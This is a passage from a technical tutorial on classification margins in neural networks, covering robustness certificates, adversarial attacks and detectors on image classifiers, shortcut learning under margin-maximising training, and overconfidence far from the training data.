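With L = 10 and a change of at most 0.25, the displacement is at most 2.5, so a prediction with a margin above about 3.54 cannot flip. More generally, a margin of m rules out a flip for every change smaller than m/(√2·L). This value is a lower bound on the input margin, and it is about 0.11 for the cat photograph with L = 10. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) gives a local version of this bound, in which L is the network's sensitivity near one input. The ratio of margin to sensitivity does not depend on the scale of the logits, because doubling every logit doubles both m and L.

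A usable L is hard to find. Wu and Yu point out that the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid choice for common activation functions. But this product is for the worst case, in which every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can. If each of ten layers can double a change, the product gives L = 1,024, and guaranteeing a prediction against an input change of 0.25 then requires a margin of about 362. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, call such bounds vacuous for standard pretrained networks. Engineers can instead design a network so that L is 1, but this lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

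Randomised smoothing avoids the need for L by changing the classifier. The program adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if a share p of noisy copies (more than half) falls in the winning class, no change to the input smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the safe distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The margin that matters here is the lead in votes. The guarantee applies to the vote and says nothing about the original network's single decision, and since p is an estimate from a finite sample, there is a small chance that it fails. It also takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes for each input, which Zhang and colleagues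 regard as too slow for real-time use.

### A rule calibrated on unlabelled images

Kalita and Singh found a way to use their inequality with less computation when the changes come from a fixed list. Their list had six mild edits: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression.

1. Collect n calibration images, which need no labels. Apply all the edits to each one, and record R, which is √2 times the largest logit displacement that any edit causes.
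2. Choose a tolerated failure rate β. Sort the n values of R and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − β), rounded up, as the threshold. For 1,000 images and β = 0.05 this is the 951st smallest.
3. Certify a new image if its logit margin is above the threshold. This takes one forward pass.

The flip inequality implies that an edit can flip a certified image only if the image's R is above the threshold. If the new image and the calibration images are drawn at random from the same source, the new image's R is equally likely to take any rank among their R values, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most β. This method is a form of conformal prediction, and it makes no assumption about how the network works.

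The failure rate stayed below β in all 84 test runs of the rule, which covered seven networks and four image collections, with three random seeds for each pairing.

| Tolerated rate β | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | Below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

β limits the share of all images that are both certified and flipped, so the guarantee for certified images alone is weaker. With β = 5% and 23.2% of images certified, it would allow about a fifth of the certified images to flip. Only about one in a thousand did. The rule is conservative because it treats every displacement as if it pointed straight at the runner-up, so it certifies few images where margins are small relative to displacements. At β = 5%, it certified 63.5% of images for transformer networks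 on one set of photographs, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.

The same paper also used the calibration images to estimate how likely a prediction with a given margin is to flip, by counting how often √2 times the displacement reached that margin. The estimates averaged 0.23 on the convolutional networks, where the true flip rate was 0.05.

The calibration images have to resemble the images in use. If the logits of a new kind of image move further under the same edits, the old threshold is too low and the guarantee no longer holds. Kalita and Singh took a threshold from ordinary CIFAR-10 images and applied it to corrupted ones. None of the certified predictions changed, but the rule was almost useless because it certified at most 0.8% of the corrupted images. Calibration needs no labels, so an engineer can restore the guarantee for the listed edits by recalibrating on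 images from the new source. The guarantee still doesn't cover fog or a new camera unless someone can simulate those changes and add them to the list.

### From single inputs to a shifted distribution

Input margins can also limit the error on a whole shifted data set, given one strong assumption. Suppose every new example arises from an example of the original kind whose input moved some distance and whose label stayed the same, and let W be the average distance moved. (Mathematicians call the smallest such average, over all ways of pairing old examples with new ones, a Wasserstein distance.) Then for any distance r,

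error on the new data ≤ q(r) + W/r,

where q(r) is the share of original examples that the classifier gets wrong or that have an input margin of at most r.

To see why, suppose the classifier gets a new example wrong. If it got the original right with an input margin above r, the input must have moved by more than r, because a shorter move couldn't have changed the decision. So every new error comes either from the share q(r) or from a move longer than r. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction W/r of the moves can be that long, since otherwise they alone would push the average above W.

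Suppose 10% of the original examples are misclassified or have an input margin of at most 0.5, and inputs move by 0.05 on average. With r = 0.5, the bound is q(r) + W/r = 10% + 0.05/0.5 = 20%. The W/r term allows for a tenth of the inputs moving by about 0.5 while the rest stay where they are. If we knew that no input moved by more than 0.5, we could drop this term and the bound would be 10%. A larger r shrinks W/r but raises q(r), so we would try several values of r and keep the one that gives the lowest bound.

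The proofs for voting classifiers lack this link between old and new data. However, attacks can only overestimate input margins, so a valid q(r) requires certificates, which are scarce for ordinary networks. Many real shifts also break the assumption about labels. When the right answer to an unchanged question changes, as with Lionel Messi's team, W can be zero while the error rises to any level. An input from a new class has no original with the same label. A change in class frequencies also breaks the pairing. If drusen cases rise from 8% to 25% of the retinal scans, the additional cases have no original drusen scans to pair with. An engineer who knows the new frequencies can still apply the bound to each class separately.

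Other shifts preserve the labels but move the inputs too far for the bound to be useful. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, rotating photographs of scenes by two degrees moved them by 50.9 on average, measured as straight-line distance over all pixels with values from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows an ImageNet photograph with a misclassified version only about 0.19 away. The networks and image sizes differ, but with distances like these W/r is far above 1, so the bound gives no information. The rotation flipped only 5.2% of decisions. Natural changes move inputs a long way, but mostly in directions that don't lead to the nearest boundary.

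### Do logit margins track input margins?

A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the input margin, but as Ngnawé and colleagues note, it doesn't determine which inputs have larger input margins. With L = 10, one input could have an input margin of 1 and a logit margin of 8, while another had an input margin of 2 and a logit margin of 3. Experiments are needed to test whether the two margins rank inputs the same way in practice, and the answer depends on how the network learned.

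*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports that in ordinary networks, virtually any correctly classified input is very close to a decision boundary in a few directions, but far from it in most random directions.

Ordinary training can reduce the average input margin, which is the distance from an example to the decision boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated input margins throughout training on three sets of small images. The average rose during the first pass through the data, then fell while accuracy improved. It was about the same for training and test images, which counts against overfitting as the explanation. Wu and Yu saw a similar pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, for which they could compute every distance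 exactly. The smallest input margin rose, as one would expect from support vector machines, but the average fell, even after the classifier labelled every training example correctly. In this setting, training also lengthens the weight vector without limit, so logit margins can keep growing while most examples move closer to the boundary.

In adversarial training, researchers attack the images during training and teach the network to label the attacked versions correctly. In the experiments by Mickisch and colleagues, this largely stopped the decline in the average input margin. When Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained with attacks of increasing size in *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, accuracy under attack rose by smaller and smaller amounts, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling. They suspect that adversarial training pushes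 the boundary further than necessary in the directions that attacks use.

An adversarially trained network resists attacks on some inputs but not others, and the logit margin might predict which. An input is vulnerable at size ε if its input margin is at most ε. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε and every finite set of inputs, some logit-margin threshold separates the vulnerable inputs from the rest.

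If the model is margin-consistent, both margins put the inputs in the same order. The largest logit margin among the vulnerable inputs can then serve as the threshold, and the inputs at or below it are exactly the vulnerable ones. If the model isn't margin-consistent, some input A has a larger input margin than another input B, but its logit margin is no larger. When ε equals B's input margin, B is vulnerable and A is not, but any threshold high enough to include B also includes A.

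Real models are only approximately consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close they come in 32 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most of them from a public collection. They estimated the input margins of 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest point across the boundary at any distance. To check the estimates, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255 with the accuracy under a standard set of attacks of that size. The two figures differed by about one percentage point on average. They then computed Kendall's correlation between logit margins and input margins.

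For 30 of the 32 networks, the rank correlation between the two margins was between 0.68 and 0.86, so the margins put at least 84% of image pairs in the same order. The table also shows how well the logit margin identified vulnerable images, including for five ImageNet networks that the group tested on 1,000 images. "False alarms" are robust images that the logit margin flags when the threshold is high enough to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

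| Networks | Kendall correlation | AUROC for vulnerable images | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 25% to 36% |
| First exception (CIFAR-10) | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| First exception, learned score | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
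| Second exception (CIFAR-10) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Second exception, learned score | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The two exceptions were trained with methods that directly enlarge input margins, which may or may not be why they differed. Neither network was weak, and the second classified 64% of images under attack correctly, more than most of the others. A model can therefore score well against attacks and still have unreliable logit margins. Using the exact distance in feature space instead of the logit margin barely helped.

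A small additional network did help. The group trained it on the features of 5,000 images to predict their input margins, which gave the "learned score" in the table. The improvement suggests that the features of these two models contain information about distance to the boundary that is lost in the logits. The group tentatively attributes the successful cases to feature layers that roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. If so, very long training could destroy the effect, because it tends to collapse all the features of a class towards one point.

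Where it holds, margin consistency saves a lot of computation. The researchers attacked only 500 images to set a threshold, and could then estimate accuracy under attack for the whole test set quite closely, except on the two inconsistent networks. However, all their test images came from the same source as the training data, so their results don't show that logit margins still track input margins after a shift. They left other sources to future work. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) builds on margin consistency to classify microscope slides of lung tumours, and repeats the warning that input margins mean little in networks without adversarial training.

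### Attacked inputs with high confidence

The margins discussed so far are those of unaltered inputs. In use, a system may receive an input that someone has already attacked, and the margin of that input can be badly misleading, depending largely on where the attack stops. FAB stops just across the decision boundary, so the altered images have tiny logit margins. In most of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, 99% of these images had a logit margin below 0.2, while the thresholds for flagging vulnerable images were all above 1. An attacker who wants to avoid being flagged will push the image further past the boundary to give it a larger margin.

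Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how far such an attacker can get. Suppose a change of size δ turns an input with margin m into one with a different decision and margin m′. Then

m′ ≤ √2 · L · δ − m.

To turn a prediction with margin m into a different one with margin m′, an attack must shift the gap between the two classes' logits by at least m + m′. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of size δ can shift that gap by at most √2·L·δ, so m′ is at most √2·L·δ − m. With L = 10, δ = 0.25 and m = 1.5, the attacked input has a margin of at most about 2.04. When L is small, attacked inputs must have small margins, so a detector can reject every input whose margin is suspiciously low. Ordinary networks have a large L, so the bound allows a very confident wrong answer.

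Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in small steps, each chosen to make the true class less likely. The steps continue after the decision has flipped, and they keep increasing the wrong class's lead. The table gives the AUROC for telling unaltered images from attacked ones. The budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel.

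| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency under six mild edits | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Movement of the features under the same edits | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The model was usually more confident in its prediction for the attacked image than for the original, even at the smallest attack budget, and almost always was at the largest. Someone who trusted only high-confidence answers would have selected the attacked images.

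The consistency score combines how often the decision stays the same across the six edits with how steady the confidence is. It works here because blurring or compressing an image partly undoes an attack's finely tuned changes. On unaltered images, the score was worse than plain confidence at finding errors, so its advantage is limited to inputs with distorted logits.

For the attacks in the table, the attacker ignored the detector. In a second experiment on four of the networks, the attacker also tried to keep the decision steady under the six edits. With a heavy weight on steadiness and a budget of 4/255, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of attacks changed the decision, compared with 98% before. With a lighter weight, 70% of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was 0.67, which was a better result for the attacker. The consistency check makes attacks harder but isn't a dependable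 defence, and a stronger attacker might do better still.

Zhang and colleagues' detector compares an input's margin with an estimate of the network's sensitivity near that input. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, one version flagged 93.6% of unaltered images when set to catch attacks of size up to 0.5. Adversarial training separated the margins of unaltered and attacked images enough to make the detector usable. It still caught at least 99% of attacks, although it also flagged 32.2% of unaltered images.

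### From attacks to natural shifts

If adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data, one might hope that it protects against natural changes as well. For random noise there is a good reason to expect this. Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at distance d, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is also σ, however many pixels the image has. If the error rate under noise is μ, then

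d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore implies an error at a distance of about 0.23. This calculation uses the smoothing formula with p = 1 − μ, and the smoothing certificate is exact for a flat boundary. Ford and colleagues point out that this distance is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so typical noise at this level moves it by about 5.54, more than 20 times as far. A network can classify 99% of these noisy images correctly and still make an error on an image much closer to the original.

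Ford and colleagues compared this formula with real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level that gives a 1% error rate, then used an attack to find the nearest error. Most results were close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than predicted. Both adversarial training and training on noisy images increased the distance to the boundary and the tolerance for noise, so the two properties tend to go together. The one exception they found was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small attacks but tolerated noise no better than before.

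Other changes gave mixed results. On a benchmark with 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five levels of severity, adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and helped most with blur, but it lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained network was right on 55% of images and the ordinary one on 86%. Training on noise had a similar weakness, and its benefits could be fragile. An ImageNet network trained this way was right on 57% of very noisy images, but on only 10% of the same images after ordinary JPEG compression, a change that a person would hardly notice.

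The distance a change moves an image explains little about whether the decision flips. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, brightening CIFAR-10 images moved them twice as far as JPEG compression did, but brightening flipped 2.8% of decisions and compression flipped 21.7%. A large input margin means that no small change, in any direction, will flip the decision. Fog and contrast changes move images much farther than that, and whether the decision survives them depends on which features the network uses.

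Adversarial errors also differ in kind from ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task whose true class boundary they knew. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay near that boundary, on images that people would also find hard. Attacks found errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only altered images that the task itself could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained resembled ordinary ones. In this task at least, most adversarial errors are on images that natural data would never contain.

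Artificial corruptions only approximate the changes that come with new cameras, places and years. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often brought little or no robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases, but still left a large gap between accuracy on the standard test set and accuracy under natural shifts.

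## How can a model be wrong with a large margin?

A model can be wrong with a large margin if it relies on a shortcut feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but not in all the data the model is later given. When the shortcut fails, it can push the score just as strongly towards the wrong class. A margin can also be large because the input is far from the training data and has large values. Ordinary training encourages shortcuts, partly because it tends to enlarge margins.

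### Training towards large margins

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower a loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, it is

ln(1 + exp(−m)),

where m = y·f(x) is the labelled margin and f(x) is the logit of class +1 minus that of class −1. This loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it a little by making margins larger.

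Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some linear boundary separates the data, gradient descent makes a linear classifier's weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which a support vector machine would choose. The loss on an example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples with the smallest margins eventually contribute most of each update. After t steps, the distance to the maximum-margin direction is typically of order 1/ln t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it, while the loss falls about a thousandfold.

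*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to a class of deep networks that includes those without offsets that use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin keeps rising. It approaches a value that meets the standard conditions for a maximum, though a larger margin may exist.

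The claim that training maximises margins is only loosely true of modern models. Engineers often train large language models with a different algorithm, Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. If the learning rate falls quickly enough, Adam maximises a margin normalised by the largest single weight. With a constant learning rate, it can fail to do so. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) proved that for linear networks with more than two layers, no fixed convex measure of weight size defines a margin that Adam always maximises. Each run still tends towards a large margin of some kind, but the measure of weight size that defines it depends on the run's history.

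### A shortcut with a larger margin

Suppose every training example has a stable feature equal to y and a shortcut equal to 3y. In photographs where all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, for example, the stable feature could be the animal's shape and the shortcut its background. A linear classifier with weights (a, b) gives every example a margin of a + 3b. Among weight vectors of length 1, (1, 3)/√10 gives the largest margin, √10 ≈ 3.16. Gradient descent from zero weights follows this direction from the first step, because every step adds a multiple of (1, 3).

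If the shortcut reverses, so that cows stand on sand and camels on grass, the features become y and −3y. The margin is then (1 − 9)/√10, or about −2.53, so the classifier gets every decision wrong with a confidence of 0.93. The table compares this classifier with two others. Adam takes steps of the same size for both weights here, so it gives the two features equal weight.

| Classifier | Weights | Margin in training | Margin after the shortcut reverses |
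|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | (1, 3)/√10 | 3.16 | −2.53 |
| Adam from zero weights, rescaled to length 1 | (1, 1)/√2 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| Stable feature only | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

An engineer who compared logit margins would prefer the maximum-margin classifier to the stable one both before and after the change.

A single exception in the training data prevents this. Suppose one cow stands on sand, so its margin is a − 3b while the others' is a + 3b. The smaller of the two is largest when b is zero, so the maximum-margin classifier now ignores the background. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) makes the same observation about data with cows and camels on both backgrounds. The example doesn't explain why networks often rely on shortcuts even though real data usually contains exceptions.

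### Why exceptions may not help

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute part of this problem to the variation among real examples. They trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and found that the shortest weight vector giving every example a margin of at least 1 grew longer as they added examples. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the shortcut for most examples and the stable features only for the few where the shortcut fails. They call this a geometric skew.

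Their theorem covers linear classifiers on tasks where the stable features determine the label and the shortcut takes two values, here ±1. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the examples, using only stable features in both cases. The maximum-margin classifier's weight on the shortcut, w, then satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

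Reversing the shortcut subtracts 2w from the margin of an example that followed it. If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6, so a margin of 1 falls to −0.2 or less and the model misclassifies the example. If r is 0.9, w is at most 0.11, so the margin stays at 0.78 or more and the example is still classified correctly.

The group found similar failures in deep networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, most of the training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test photographs were green, accuracy fell by about 20% or more. The group traced this drop to a correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels that was too subtle to notice by looking at the images.

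Noise can also make it easy for a model to fit the training examples where a shortcut disagrees with the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave each artificial example a stable feature equal to the label, a shortcut of size 10 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

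The classifier had memorised the exceptions. Suppose its weights on the random numbers are the sum of the exceptions' vectors of random numbers, each multiplied by that exception's label. With d random numbers per example, this raises the exceptions' margins in proportion to d, but changes the other examples' margins only by a random amount proportional to √d. The shortcut can classify those other examples correctly with a small weight, since a feature of size 10 needs a weight of only 0.1 to produce a margin of 1. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if exceptions are rare enough, there are enough random numbers and the shortcut is large enough. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer weights than training examples, as in their experiment.

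Even where the maximum-margin classifier gives the shortcut no weight, training may stop long before reaching that classifier. If 10% of the training examples in the two-feature example are exceptions, the first step moves the weights in proportion to the average of each feature times the label, because all examples start with the same loss. This average is 1 for the stable feature and 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 for the shortcut. Later steps correct the imbalance slowly. Under the closely related loss exp(−m), the shortcut's contribution to the score settles at about 1.1 (half the logarithm of 9), while the stable feature's contribution grows roughly as ln t, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. The shortcut's contribution is still about 0.17 times the stable feature's at t = 1,000 and 0.08 times at t = 1,000,000. By then the classifier gets the exceptions right, but a reversed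 shortcut several times stronger than in training could still flip its decisions.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio shrinks as 1/ln t in a wider class of tasks, and that it is larger when the shortcut agrees with the label more often. They call this a statistical skew. To test it on neural networks, they built a data set in which every image appeared once with a helpful shortcut and once with a misleading one, then duplicated the helpful copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change the maximum-margin classifier, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut, both for digits and for CIFAR-10 photographs.

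Learning speed also matters in other analyses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simplified model in which feature strengths are the same in every example. In that model, a shortcut is initially learned faster than a stable feature exactly when s(2α − 1) > c, where s is the strength of the shortcut, c is the strength of the stable feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a linear shortcut dominates a more complicated stable feature in a two-layer ReLU network when the spurious correlation is as strong as possible. Batch size may matter too. In the game-theoretic model of *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), steps computed on the whole data set favour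 shortcuts, while steps on small random batches favour stable features.

### Making margins equal

Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins instead of large ones. They prove that in their linear setting, if there are more examples than weights, a classifier with the same positive margin on every training example must use only the stable feature. Each example gives one equation for the weights. Weights that use only the stable feature satisfy all of these equations, and with enough varied examples no other solution exists.

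The guarantee holds only if the shortcut sometimes fails. In the original two-feature example, every example gives the same equation, a + 3b = 3.16. The maximum-margin classifier satisfies it, so all the margins are equal. Adding one example where the shortcut fails gives a second equation, a − 3b = 3.16, and together the two equations force b to be zero.

The group designed or adapted four losses that discourage margins from growing past a certain point. One simply adds a penalty proportional to f(x)². They tested the losses on three data sets:

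- Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the shortcut is a background of water or land.
- CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a celebrity's hair is blond and the shortcut is gender.
- CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups.

The table gives accuracy in the worst group, where a group is a combination of label and shortcut. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast are existing methods that use a first model to guess which examples break the shortcut, then train a second model with extra emphasis on those examples. "Group labels" means that the researchers knew the groups in the data they used to choose settings such as the learning rate.

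| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with group labels | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Just Train Twice, with group labels | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% |
| Correct-n-Contrast, with group labels | 81.1% | 68.0% | 68.8% |
| Four margin-control losses, with group labels | 79.4% to 82.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% | 67.8% to 69.9% |
| Ordinary, without group labels | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
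| Just Train Twice, without group labels | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast, without group labels | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Four margin-control losses, without group labels | 70.3% to 76.7% | 74.5% to 78.7% | 65.6% to 67.8% |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every data set, and their advantage over the two-stage methods was clearest without group labels. However, each figure averages only two runs, and changing the settings for ordinary training on CelebA could change worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. The networks also had far more weights than training examples, so many different solutions can have equal margins and the theorem doesn't apply. Margin control reduced but didn't eliminate the damage from shortcuts in these tests.

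### Shortcuts that survive margin control

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that large margins are not the only major cause of shortcut learning. It uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. The paper studies linear networks on data that forms clusters, such as waterbirds on water or waterbirds on land. Patterns that belong to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

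The shortcut also keeps its influence after training if the network minimises squared error. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, and the examples scatter around them with variance σ² in every direction. The weight on the direction of a cluster that holds a share π of the data then has size

π / (σ² + π).

When σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. When σ² = 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The imbalance therefore comes from the scatter within clusters.

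Lim and colleagues then proved that as the penalty on f(x)² tested by Puli and colleagues becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error would give. A strong penalty keeps all margins near zero, where cross-entropy is approximately ln 2 − m/2. Adding (λ/2)m² makes the loss lowest at m = 1/(2λ). This is squared error with a smaller target, which shrinks the margins but leaves the decisions unchanged. A model trained with a very strong penalty therefore still relies on any shortcut it would learn under squared error.

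The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the stable feature. Puli and colleagues assume that it has the same value for every example in a class, so a linear classifier can give all examples equal margins. In the clusters that Lim and colleagues study, examples scatter in every direction, so no linear classifier can make the margins equal, and the best compromise favours the larger clusters. Real images seem closer to the second case, although a deep network might learn features with little scatter.

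Lim and colleagues' experiments partly support their theory. They coloured 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 red and 95% of those from 5 to 9 blue, then tested networks on digits with balanced colours. Accuracy was about 92% with each of cross-entropy, squared error and the margin penalty, compared with over 98% for a network trained on the original digits. The evidence from photographs is weaker. The researchers built "shortcut labels" from the network's predictions, and these labels matched the predictions only slightly better than the true labels did (about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds, and 95.3% against 95.1% on CelebA).

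Earlier training made a larger difference in another experiment. A network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs relied on the animals' colour, which matched the label in 95% of the training images. A network first trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on features other than colour.

### High confidence far from the data

A margin can also grow without any shortcut. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear in each, with logits Vx + a. If we multiply an input x by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between two logits is

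α(v_k − v_j)·x + a_k − a_j,

where v_k is the row of V for class k. The gap between the leading class and every other class grows in proportion to α.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a growing factor α makes a ReLU network's confidence approach 1. The network is linear, up to a constant, within each region of input space, and the proof requires that no region's weight matrix V has two identical rows. If the leading class gains 0.5 on each of nine rivals whenever α rises by 1, and the constant terms are ignored, confidence is about 0.94 at α = 10 and 0.9996 at α = 20. Temperature scaling only increases the α needed to reach a given confidence, and rejecting answers with low confidence doesn't help either.

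Pixel values have fixed limits, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. The researchers measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a network became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. When they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range of pixel values, each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

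They proposed training the network to give every class equal probability on noise images. A stronger version searches near each noise image for the image on which the network is most confident, and trains on that. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 0.1.

| Input | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
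|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The stronger version worked well on noise and didn't reduce accuracy, but it didn't help on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images. It also didn't remove the effect the theorem describes, because noise scaled up by a median factor of 45 still produced 99.9% confidence.

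Agustinus Kristiadi, Matthias Hein and Philipp Hennig proposed a different remedy in 2020, which is to treat some of the weights as uncertain and average the predictions over their plausible values. Scaling up an input then increases both the logits and their uncertainty, which keeps confidence from approaching 1.

The problem still matters where inputs have no natural limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the 2018 theorem to networks that predict a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a future time, which can be later than any in the training data.

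Unlike these networks, many recent models, including most language models, contain layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each input to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps a network's average output within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, and the average is over random starting weights. The paper also reports an experiment in which ordinary-sized networks trained on small proteins predicted a structural property of larger ones. The R² was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it, although both kinds of network did about equally well on small proteins.

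A limit on the output can still allow near-certainty. If a language model's last layer receives 1,024 normalised features and the weight vectors of any two tokens are at most 1 apart, the logit margin can't exceed √1,024, or 32, but a margin of 32 gives a confidence of almost exactly 1. The theorem about scaling matters less for language models, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled up. But layer normalisation does seem to affect their confidence. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), versions of GPT-2 with these layers removed were clearly more overconfident than the originals, and neurons that had helped to regulate confidence lost most of their effect.

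### What a margin leaves out

A margin is the sum of all the features' contributions, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributed. In the two-feature example, the stable feature supplies 0.32 of the margin of 3.16 and the shortcut supplies 2.85. A classifier with weights (3.16, 0) has the same margin as the original classifier on every training example, but all of it comes from the stable feature. Training margins therefore can't distinguish the two classifiers, even though the original is always wrong after the shortcut reverses and the other is always right.

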